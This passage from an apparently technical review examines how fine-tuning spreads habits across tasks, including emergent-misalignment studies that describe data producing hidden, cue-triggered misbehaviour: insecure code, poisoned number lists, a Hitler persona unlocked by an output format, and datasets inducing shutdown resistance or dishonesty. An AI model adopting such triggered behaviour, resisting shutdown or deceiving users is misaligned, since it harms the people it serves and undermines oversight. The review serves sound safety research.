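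| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Overlap | Loss on the tested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | KDE4 (translation) | 29.75% | 91.54% |
| KDE4 | SST-2 | 34.50% | 13.81% |
| SST-2 | Tatoeba (translation) | 34.25% | 99.00% |
| Tatoeba | SST-2 | 31.50% | 29.48% |

The overlap is similar in both directions, but training on sentiment labels damages translation far more than training on translation damages sentiment labelling. The other three models show the same asymmetry. A habit of writing labels is a natural explanation, since Yang and colleagues found that models trained on labels tended to write them when asked for text. Li and colleagues do not report what their models wrote, so this remains a guess.

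Performance can improve even when two tasks share components. Training the same model on Yelp reviews raised its SST-2 performance by 52.2%, with an overlap of 39.75%. Both are sentiment tasks, so the shared components could do the same job in each. The amount of overlap may affect how strongly two tasks influence each other, but whether that influence is useful depends partly on their outputs.

Unlike the format account, the component account predicts that two tasks with different output formats can still interfere if they use the same parts of the model, and that protecting those parts will reduce the interference. The two accounts are compatible because the model must represent the format somewhere, possibly in the shared components.

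### Updates that bypass shared representations

Training on a task can also cause trouble by changing the wrong part of the model. Park (2026) studied this in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, using small models trained from scratch on seven geometry tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as computing the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. The models were given only code numbers for the cities, but a model trained on all seven tasks developed an internal map from which Park could recover the cities' locations.

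Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on examples that used them in only one task. After training on finding angles, the model could also use the new cities in other tasks to a considerable extent, but after training on finding distances, it could use them only for distances.

When the model trained on two tasks at once and one of them was distance, it consistently did worse than it had after training on only the more helpful of the two. When Park tried to read the new cities' locations from the internal map, the errors were nearly ten times larger for these pairs than for the others. Park suggests that training on distances led the model to store the new cities outside the map that the tasks shared.

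Park had found that a model trained only on distances organised the cities very differently from models trained on other single tasks. This divergence partly predicted the later problems, even though the fine-tuned model had learned all seven tasks together. Park describes the link as correlational and found it in small models trained on an artificial world.

On this account, the harm depends on where in the model a task's updates go, regardless of the form its answers take. This suggests that some source tasks should leak very little, because a habit stored outside the shared representations would have no obvious way to affect other tasks. That is an extrapolation, since the experiment concerned new facts and did not measure output habits. A good test would be to teach a habit through the distance task and check whether it appears in other tasks.

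### Conflicting gradients

Gradient conflict occurs when the weight change that lowers the loss on one task would raise it on another. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses interference between updates to explain why supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one task often damages others. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic and code, using LoRA. SFT on all four tasks together raised scores by an average of 7.4% relative to the original model, but SFT on the tasks in sequence lowered them by 23.1%. Most of that fall came from logic, where accuracy dropped from 31.0% to 9.0%. Reinforcement learning improved the average in both arrangements.

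Zhu and colleagues then compared the weight changes from training on each task separately. With SFT, the cosine similarity between the changes for different tasks ranged from about 0.1 to 1 in absolute value, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions. With reinforcement learning, it averaged around 0.00001, so the changes were almost unrelated. The SFT changes were also more than 200 times larger than the reinforcement learning changes.

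If two updates point the same way, each should help the other task, at least at first, so high similarity does not in itself mean the tasks conflict. Similar updates could also come from learning a common answer style. Wang and colleagues found something like this in mT5, where real and shuffled labels produced almost identical updates at the start of training.

Zhu and colleagues' mathematical explanation may also apply to format. Their reinforcement learning method samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group average, so the scores sum to zero. If all the answers begin with the same words, the updates for those words cancel out. SFT lacks this cancellation and pushes the model towards everything in the reference answer, including its format. This would help explain why reinforcement learning disturbs shared formats less. It would not prevent a leak when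 some sampled answers show a habit and the reward favours it, as with OpenAI's goblins.

The gradient account predicts that harm increases with gradient conflict, even between tasks with different formats. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, tested this on several sets of image tasks and on GLUE, with three random seeds per setting. More conflict was associated with poorer optimisation but had little or no correlation with accuracy on new examples. The models had a separate output head for each task, so the result concerns negative transfer in general, not the spread of output habits.

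Mueller and colleagues also found that the benefit or harm from other tasks appeared early in training. In one test, they trained a model to classify clothing images alongside a second clothing dataset whose labels were either correct or shuffled. Correct labels improved the model's accuracy on new images, and shuffled labels reduced it. The gap was already visible when the training loss was more than a thousand times its final value, so incomplete learning of the task can't explain it.

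In the toy model, conflict limits the leak. The source raises f and the other categories pull it back down; without that opposition, f stays at 1/2. An untrained target contributes no gradient, so it can't oppose the source. Gradient conflict during training therefore can't explain why mT5 answered trivia questions with "True" or "False" after training on RTE alone.

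## When the source task teaches faulty or harmful answers

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers also behaves harmfully when asked about other subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. When they asked the model for its thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes replied that AIs should enslave humans. Most of the habits in earlier sections concerned the form of an answer, such as a label, a language or a block of code. A flawed Python function and an opinion about humanity share no such form, but several experiments show that form still affects how often the harmful answers appear.

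### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and receives code with a security flaw that the answer does not mention, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary, the tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

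Evans (2025), one of the study's authors, describes its controls in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. Training produced almost no misalignment when the code was secure, or when it was the same insecure code but the user had asked for it and given a reason. The effect therefore seemed to depend on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who did not want it. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them.

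*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* introduced new datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice. Models fine-tuned on these datasets gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier models. Emergent misalignment appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

Most studies have a language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that the resulting rates depend on the questions, the judge and these thresholds, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

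### Answers that have to look like code

Betley and colleagues also put their questions inside prompts that resembled the coding tasks. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. Evans adds that base models, which have had no training as assistants, could only be tested with such prompts because they answered plain questions with code, the kind of format leak described in earlier sections.

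For a second dataset, the team told a model to be evil and had it generate lists of numbers instead of code. They then removed that instruction and trained another model on the lists. Some of the numbers, such as 666 and 911, have bad associations, but the lists contain no words. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the test prompts were formatted like the training prompts and asked for a sequence of words. Dubiński and colleagues classify this as conditional misalignment, which appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training data.

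Their own experiments come closest to testing a mixture and an output format together. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat answers in various proportions and asked each model eight open questions 100 times each. In one condition, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs per mixture.

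| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Plain question | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

When chat made up only 10% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When the questions used the Python template, it gave nearly as many misaligned answers after training on 20% insecure code as on 90%. The toy model in the previous section behaves the same way. On some questions, the rate of misaligned answers fell as the share of insecure code rose. This resembles Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean data can strengthen a habit when the cue is present.

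However, the template contains the words "COMPLETE CODE HERE", so it suggests coding as a topic as well as requiring a fixed answer format. Asking for an equally rigid format unrelated to programming would help separate the effects of topic and format.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were safe and had the same format, so only the topic could act as the cue. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The cue can therefore be a topic or a format, depending on what distinguishes the bad examples from the rest.

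The same team found that one of the original controls also produced some misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but the rate was 7.1% when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. With the same wording, the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

### Predicting the spread

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* mentions a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well such side effects can be predicted on a larger scale in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used an automated search to collect 6,575 small datasets that each look like ordinary fine-tuning data but induce one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown.

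On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted an induced behaviour in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was correct in 86%. The data evidently contains signs of the effect, though people usually miss them.

The collection may include some weak or accidental effects. A dataset qualified if the behaviour's rate rose above the original model's margin of error and at least three test answers showed the behaviour. In the final selection, a stronger judge rescored stored answers from the same trained model, so an effect that arose by chance in one training run could pass both stages. However, many of the effects reappeared in other model families, which chance would not explain.

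Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted the spread from the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. They recorded the activations at the last token of every training prompt and averaged them to get a centre, μ. For a test prompt with activations h, the distance is

d = 1 − cos(h, μ)

where cos is the cosine similarity. They did this for 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset and tested each tuned model on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The farther a prompt was from the centre, the less evil the answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly opposite). The untuned models showed almost no such relation, at −0.07.

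These correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works. Li and colleagues correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. They also reported the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the centre, which is a confound because they leave more room for a harmful answer. The insecure code dataset had no such confound. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before tuning to explain 20–50% of the variation in later scores for single questions.

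Li and colleagues then changed the training format while trying to keep the content the same. They rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as Python functions, and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They conclude that advice produces more misalignment than code because it is closer to the test questions. But they also describe drops for every dataset they rewrote, and misalignment should have risen for insecure code rewritten as advice if their explanation were right. The rewriting sometimes changed the content too. In one example, the original code only contains a flaw, while the advice version also describes fixing it as fussy.

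The table of harmful answers from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, mentioned in an earlier section, crosses three subjects with four tasks: advice, tutoring, critique and summarising. The task mattered more than the subject. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because both can tell the user what to do. Answer format may also have contributed, but the tasks differ in both format and purpose, so the table does not isolate the effect of format.

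### A steady relation between training topic and other topics

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked how the rate of a behaviour on the training topic relates to its rate on other topics. They tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers with many different training settings. For each pair of topics, the results lay close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

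Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In an invented example with α = −1 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of questions on the training topic would give them to 16% of the new questions. Raising the first rate to 90% would raise the second to 41%.

For models trained on medical questions and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the fitted line explained 97% of the variation (R² = 0.97). The line was less accurate for models left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. When trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

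Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line relating how strongly it learned the behaviour to how far the behaviour spread. When these changes reduced the spread, it was mostly because the model had learned the behaviour less well. LoRA and full fine-tuning also had similar slopes in the model where Mukherjee and colleagues compared them. A LoRA experiment might therefore understate how strongly a model learns a behaviour without much distorting how far it spreads for a given strength.

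Training only the last three layers reduced the slope for unsafe advice. It made little difference for flattery, which was about as common on new topics as on the training topic.

All the topics here involve similar questions from people seeking advice. Given the results from the grid of subjects and tasks, we would expect behaviour to spread most strongly between such questions. The line shows that behaviour can be predictable across topics, but it does not cover changes in the form of the answer.

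### Good answers in the wrong setting

Correct source answers can also teach behaviour that is harmful in other tasks. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that are right in their own setting and tested them where the same behaviour would be wrong. One set of 1,000 examples recommends choosing animals by sex for breeding, and its test concerns equal treatment of people. Another encourages researchers to keep and share data, and its test concerns the private data of app users. Tülu 3 similarly carried over a behaviour that was right in its source task when it denied true inventions.

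Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on the gender questions and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on the privacy questions. A third test measured misaligned answers on physical safety after the models were trained on factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs. The share rose from 6–7% to 17–18% for the two Qwen models. For the Llama models, it started above 20% and rose by about six percentage points.

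The effect stayed fairly narrow. No model exceeded 2% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, so a general safety test would have missed the problem. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help on the privacy task, but 50 good examples from the target setting brought the rate back to about its original level. This fits the earlier observation that a task's own training data corrects a leak, while data from elsewhere may not.

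Bakman and colleagues wrote the training and test questions in matching pairs, so these rates show what can happen when the questions are closely related, not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Rewording the test questions lowered the rates but left them well above the original models', so shared words were only part of the cause.

They found a milder case in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. They selected 391 examples where the model picks one option from a list, such as which vehicle to avoid if you do not want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more likely than models trained on 391 random examples to pick a group when asked which job applicants to avoid. Both kinds of request have the same structure and form of answer, so this closely resembles a leaked output habit.

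The training and test prompts produced similar activations, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. To test whether this similarity caused misalignment to spread, Bakman and colleagues subtracted the test prompts' average activation from the training prompts' activations during fine-tuning. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases, but the models also fitted the training answers less well, with a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94. Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that weaker learning would itself reduce the spread, so the subtraction may have worked partly by weakening learning.

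### A surface habit or a change of character

Evans explains emergent misalignment as a change in the character the model imitates. An honest assistant is unlikely to write code with a hidden flaw and a malicious one is more likely to, so each training step on such code makes malicious answers slightly more likely. Being malicious only on coding requests would lower the training loss just as well, but when every example is harmful, none of them trains the model not to be malicious elsewhere. The other explanation is that a habit of giving bad answers spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, for example in format.

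The control in which users asked for insecure code supports the explanation that the model's character changed. The answers were the same as in the main experiment, so a habit carried by their form should have spread about as far, but it hardly spread to plain questions. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also supports this explanation, with evidence that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for the model than misalignment confined to the training task. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified internal features that resemble a misaligned character and can be used to steer the behaviour.

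But the idea that models learn a single evil character does not fit the evidence well. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour often differed in which kinds had increased. Li and colleagues compared the internal directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers. Models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Even between bad medical advice and the same advice written as code, it was only 0.46.

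Li and colleagues also argue that an evil character should behave badly at any distance from the training data. When they told models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and evil answers was close to zero. But the correlation was +0.69 for one model and −0.66 for Olmo, and fine-tuning Olmo gave almost the same value as the instruction did. These differences between models weaken the comparison as evidence against a change of character.

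Character hardly seems relevant in the grid study. Its researchers trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, such as the last step of a sequence and the first. They called one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither is harmful. After training on the "misaligned" answer for one combination of subject and task, the model also gave "misaligned" answers more often for other combinations, especially on similar tasks. This kind of spread doesn't require a human-like personality, although the model could still have learned a general switch between the two kinds of answer.

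Some of the effect may also come from forgetting. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that fine-tuning undoes a model's restraints, so that it goes back towards simply predicting text. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted answers caused more. But loss of restraint cannot easily explain why the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

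Most of these studies train on one narrow dataset. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that this greatly exaggerates how much the behaviour would spread to plain questions after training on a broad mixture, but exaggerates it much less for prompts that resemble the source task. At least one production model has reportedly shown such a side effect. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

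A request for a particular output format can also be enough to bring out a character that a model has learned in training. Betley and colleagues built a dataset of 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, and mixed it with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer between a start marker and an end marker. GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues found that, when a prompt did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. No single training answer was harmful, so the model must have combined them into something like a character.

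## Whether a leak reproduces when the random seed changes

Repeating a fine-tuning run with a different random seed shows whether a leak comes from the training data or from chance. Most of the experiments described so far used single runs, including those behind Krishna and colleagues' table of sources and targets and the comparison of Tülu 3 models with and without CoCoNot. Studies that repeat their runs find that some habits are the same every time, while others appear in only some runs.

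### What the seed changes

The seed sets the order of the training examples and, under LoRA, the starting values of some added weights. Full fine-tuning often adds no new weights, so the seed mainly changes the order. The order matters because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left.

The toy model of shared formats shows how this can change a leak without affecting the trained task. Training on the source only requires the format's weight f and the source's own weight s to add up to 1. If they start at random values f₀ and s₀ instead of zero, gradient descent ends at

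f = 1/2 + (f₀ − s₀)/2

The source category reaches a total of 1 whatever the starting values, so its test results are the same for every seed. The total for an untrained category in the same format depends only on f and the category's own starting weight, and f changes with the seed.

Testing adds a second kind of chance variation. The test questions are only a sample of the possible questions, and a model that picks its words at random can answer the same question differently each time. Asking more questions reduces this noise but does not reduce the effect of the seed. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs of runs where one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour than the other. The largest difference in behaviour shrank steadily as they tested more answers, which means much of it was test noise.

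### Accuracy and answer habits

In 2020, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT with different seeds. The copies performed similarly on the task they were trained on but very differently on a test designed to expose shortcuts. A leak also involves behaviour outside the task where it was learned, so similar scores on that task across seeds are weak evidence that the leak will reproduce.

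Even on the trained task, runs with similar scores can give different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the classifier RoBERTa-large separately on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, with five seeds each. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% and varied by well under a percentage point, yet any two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions.

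Accuracy on the SuperGLUE version of RTE averaged only 69.6%, with a reported spread of 18.22. Zhou and colleagues call this spread a variance, but their formula is for a standard deviation. If it is a standard deviation, the result would fit three runs near 85% and two near 47%, about what guessing would give. This reading is plausible because the GLUE version of the same task averaged 84.04%. Their MRPC example is unreliable. They report that two runs were both right on 52.33% of questions, but two runs that each get about 90% right must both be right on at least about 80%.

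The seed can also change a model's output prior, meaning how often it gives each label. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports results for RoBERTa retrained with ten seeds. On one dataset, accuracy was 51.0% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, but recall, the share of positive items that the model labelled positive, was 59.0% with a standard deviation of 25.6 points. Accuracy can stay this level only if the runs that correctly label more positive items also mislabel more negative ones, so the seed changed the output prior far more than the accuracy.

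Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar shift in a large model that generates written answers. They used LoRA to teach Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek and tested it on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, after spending several weeks treating the disappointing scores as a data problem and building five more training sets.

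| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the required final line | Median share of Greek in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

If the three subjects count equally, the fall in logic accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the first two averages. The logic test has three possible answers, and its score is the average of the model's accuracy on questions with each correct answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos mention a change of seed that cut accuracy on "True" questions from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not change the other two accuracies, because the model had begun to answer "Unknown" instead of "True". That would lower the logic score by 22 points, about as much as the fall in the table. The apparent general loss of ability may therefore have been mostly a change in which answer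 the model favours on logic questions.

The language of the reasoning did not change with the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that a habit already at 100% has little room to vary, but the median length of the reasoning also stayed between 132 and 152 words. The rate of leaving out the final line, which is also a format habit, ranged from 3% to 41% across seeds, so some format habits are evidently much more stable than others.

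The standard deviation of the average score across the three seeds was 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the usual margin of error for 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7. Suppose the invented reading test from the first section had the same amounts of noise. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of

√(2 × (4.4² + 1.7²)) ≈ 6.7 points

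The 11-point leak in that example would be only about 1.6 times this 6.7-point figure, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in ten. Unlimited test questions would reduce the 6.7 points only to 6.2.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions after testing whether their results reproduced across random seeds. One accuracy difference remained, a gap of 6.9 points between training recipes (p = 0.0008). This difference is smaller than the gap between the best and worst seeds, but it holds up because they estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

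### Unwanted behaviour

The choice of pretrained model may matter more than the seed or the fine-tuning data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers with and without the biasing element in the prompt. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination.

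Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases in fine-tuned OLMo and T5 models were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another. On average, though, bias scores varied only slightly more across seeds than scores on a knowledge test. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, so the groups overlap heavily either way. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so some of the effect attributed to pretraining may come from those differences. Grouping by pretraining also scored higher for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

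Changing the random seed can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds each, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each version fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four epochs on the Dolly data, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

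That range may overstate the effect of the seed, because the models chose their words partly at random in this test. With 440 requests, such sampling can produce a standard deviation of up to two points. Fraser and colleagues had 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, and in the most extreme of 20 groups of five, sampling alone could produce a gap of nearly eight points. When they turned off random sampling so that only the seed could matter, they still found some variation.

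*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a leaked failure reproduces with a different seed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, trained the same models on secure code as a control, and repeated both with a second seed. Each model completed 240 unrelated sentences three times, and a judge scored every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. Two of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds, and three were with only one seed. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code versions scored.

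| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models never showed the effect. (Schreiber and Goldstein give the number as six in one passage, but only seven brings the total to 12.)

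Counting models this way makes the results look less consistent than they are. With seed 100, Llama's 0.99 counts as no effect, while Qwen3-235B's 1.02 counts as an effect. All three inconsistent models moved in the same direction with both seeds, and two seeds are too few to show that the effect was absent with either one. Seed 200 gave the larger effect in all five models. If each seed put the examples in the same order for every model, that order may have contributed, and the five models would not be independent tests.

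### Why borderline effects flip

A model that always gives its likelier answer can change its behaviour abruptly when its probabilities shift slightly. For a yes/no question, let m be the logarithm of the odds of "No", so that the model answers "No" whenever m is above zero. Suppose that m varies across the questions in a category, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Then

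share of "No" answers = Φ(μ/τ)

where Φ converts a position on a standard bell curve into the share of cases below it. If a new seed raises μ from 0 to 0.5 and τ is 2, the share rises from 50% to 60%. If τ is only 0.25, the same change raises it from 50% to 98%. If μ is already far above zero compared with τ, the share stays near 100% either way.

This may be why format habits can vary so widely. Whether the model finishes with a required line probably depends little on the question, so τ would be small and many answers would change together. For reasoning in Greek, μ would be far from zero. These are guesses, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos do not report the probabilities behind either habit.

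Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a similar pattern in a skill models were meant to learn. Using Park's artificial world of cities, they pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their seed. They then fine-tuned each model to find angles between lines joining cities, using only lines within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on combinations of the two regions. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 7% to 50%.

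Yang and Park counted a model as generalising if its accuracy was above 20.5%. They sorted the 278 models by the result of one fine-tuning run, picked seven from across the range and fine-tuned each with 14 seeds.

| Group from the first run | Lowest of 14 | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 33.6% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| Good | 31.5% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| Borderline | 16.9% | 22.8% | 34.7% |
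| Borderline | 13.9% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Borderline | 9.3% | 12.9% | 30.8% |
| Poor | 4.9% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Poor | 6.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

Only the borderline models crossed the threshold in some runs and not in others. The third borderline model usually fell well short, so it seems to have been classed as borderline only because its first run happened to score unusually high.

The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance among these seven models, but that figure is inflated because Yang and Park chose the models to be different. Among 43 randomly chosen models with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed explained 73.6%. Yang and Park also fine-tuned ten public versions of Pythia-410M, a real language model, that differ only in their pretraining seed. Accuracy on a set of two-step questions ranged from 30% to 54% across the versions. If leaks behave in the same way, a leak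 could appear with all ten fine-tuning seeds on one pretrained model and with none of the ten on another.

The amount of training data can also leave a run near a threshold. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to write small programs that transform grids of numbers. The training mixture had 450 one-step programs and a varying number of two-step programs. The table shows the percentage of 500 new two-step tasks that the model solved in at least one of 64 attempts.

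| Two-step examples | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| 75 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 11.4 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| 150 | 21.6 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 24.1 |
| 200 | 21.4 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| 250 | 32.8 | 35.2 | 32.8 | 33.6 |

Ma and Anand count one run at 50 examples and one at 100 as failures, and none at 150 or more. Both failed runs had a low training loss and gave confident answers, so a developer could not have detected the failures from either. With seed 42 alone, progress seemed to stop between 100 and 200 examples and then jump, but the averages across seeds keep rising.

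They also took a set of 100 two-step examples and replaced some with programs that a single step could match. Six seeds averaged 15.1% with a tenth of the examples replaced and 11.4% with a quarter replaced, and three seeds gave about 1% with all of them replaced. They conclude that faulty examples cause a gradual decline rather than making some runs collapse and leaving others unaffected.

Inconsistent handling of unusual runs exaggerates the early part of this decline. The baseline of 18.3%, with nothing replaced, excludes a failed run and would be 16.4% if it were included. The average of 11.4% includes a run that stopped early at 4.4% and would be about 12.8% without it. The order of the three averages is the same either way.

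### How many runs are enough

If a leak appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of missing it in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with seeing no leak:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If three runs show no leak, the leak could therefore still occur in up to 63% of runs, at 95% confidence. If five runs show none, it could occur in up to 45%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 runs without a leak.

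The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Yang and Park apply it to a training method that never produced generalisation in 25 runs, and get an upper limit of 11%. But those runs came from five pretrained models with five fine-tuning seeds each. Since the pretraining seed had such a large effect in their other experiments, the 25 runs may be closer to five independent ones, which would raise the limit to 45%.

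Showing that a leak is present requires a comparison with controls. Suppose the behaviour appears in all three runs on the full mixture and in none of three runs without the source task. If the source task made no difference, each of the 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs show the behaviour would be equally likely. Only one matches the result, so the one-sided Fisher test gives p = 1/20 = 0.05. This is the lowest p-value possible with three runs per arm, and a single exception in either arm raises it to 0.2.

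The last column of the table shows how often such an experiment would succeed if the leak's true rate were 60% in mixed runs and zero in control runs.

| Runs per arm | Highest leak rate compatible with no leaks | p if every mixed run leaks and no control does | Chance of p ≤ 0.05 if 60% of mixed runs leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 0.05 | 22% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.004 | 34% |
| 6 | 39% | 0.001 | 54% |
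| 10 | 26% | 0.000005 | 95% |

Most of the repeated experiments in earlier sections used three runs, which would usually be too few to detect an inconsistent leak of this kind if each run is classed only as leaking or not. The same test suggests caution about Ma and Anand's threshold of 150 examples. Two of their 12 runs with 25 to 100 examples failed, and none of their 12 runs with 150 or more did. If failures were equally likely in both groups, the two failures would both fall in the first group 24% of the time.

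Using the measured rate of the habit, instead of a yes/no verdict on each run, makes better use of the same runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the number of seeds per arm needed to detect a difference Δ with 90% probability at the 5% level:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

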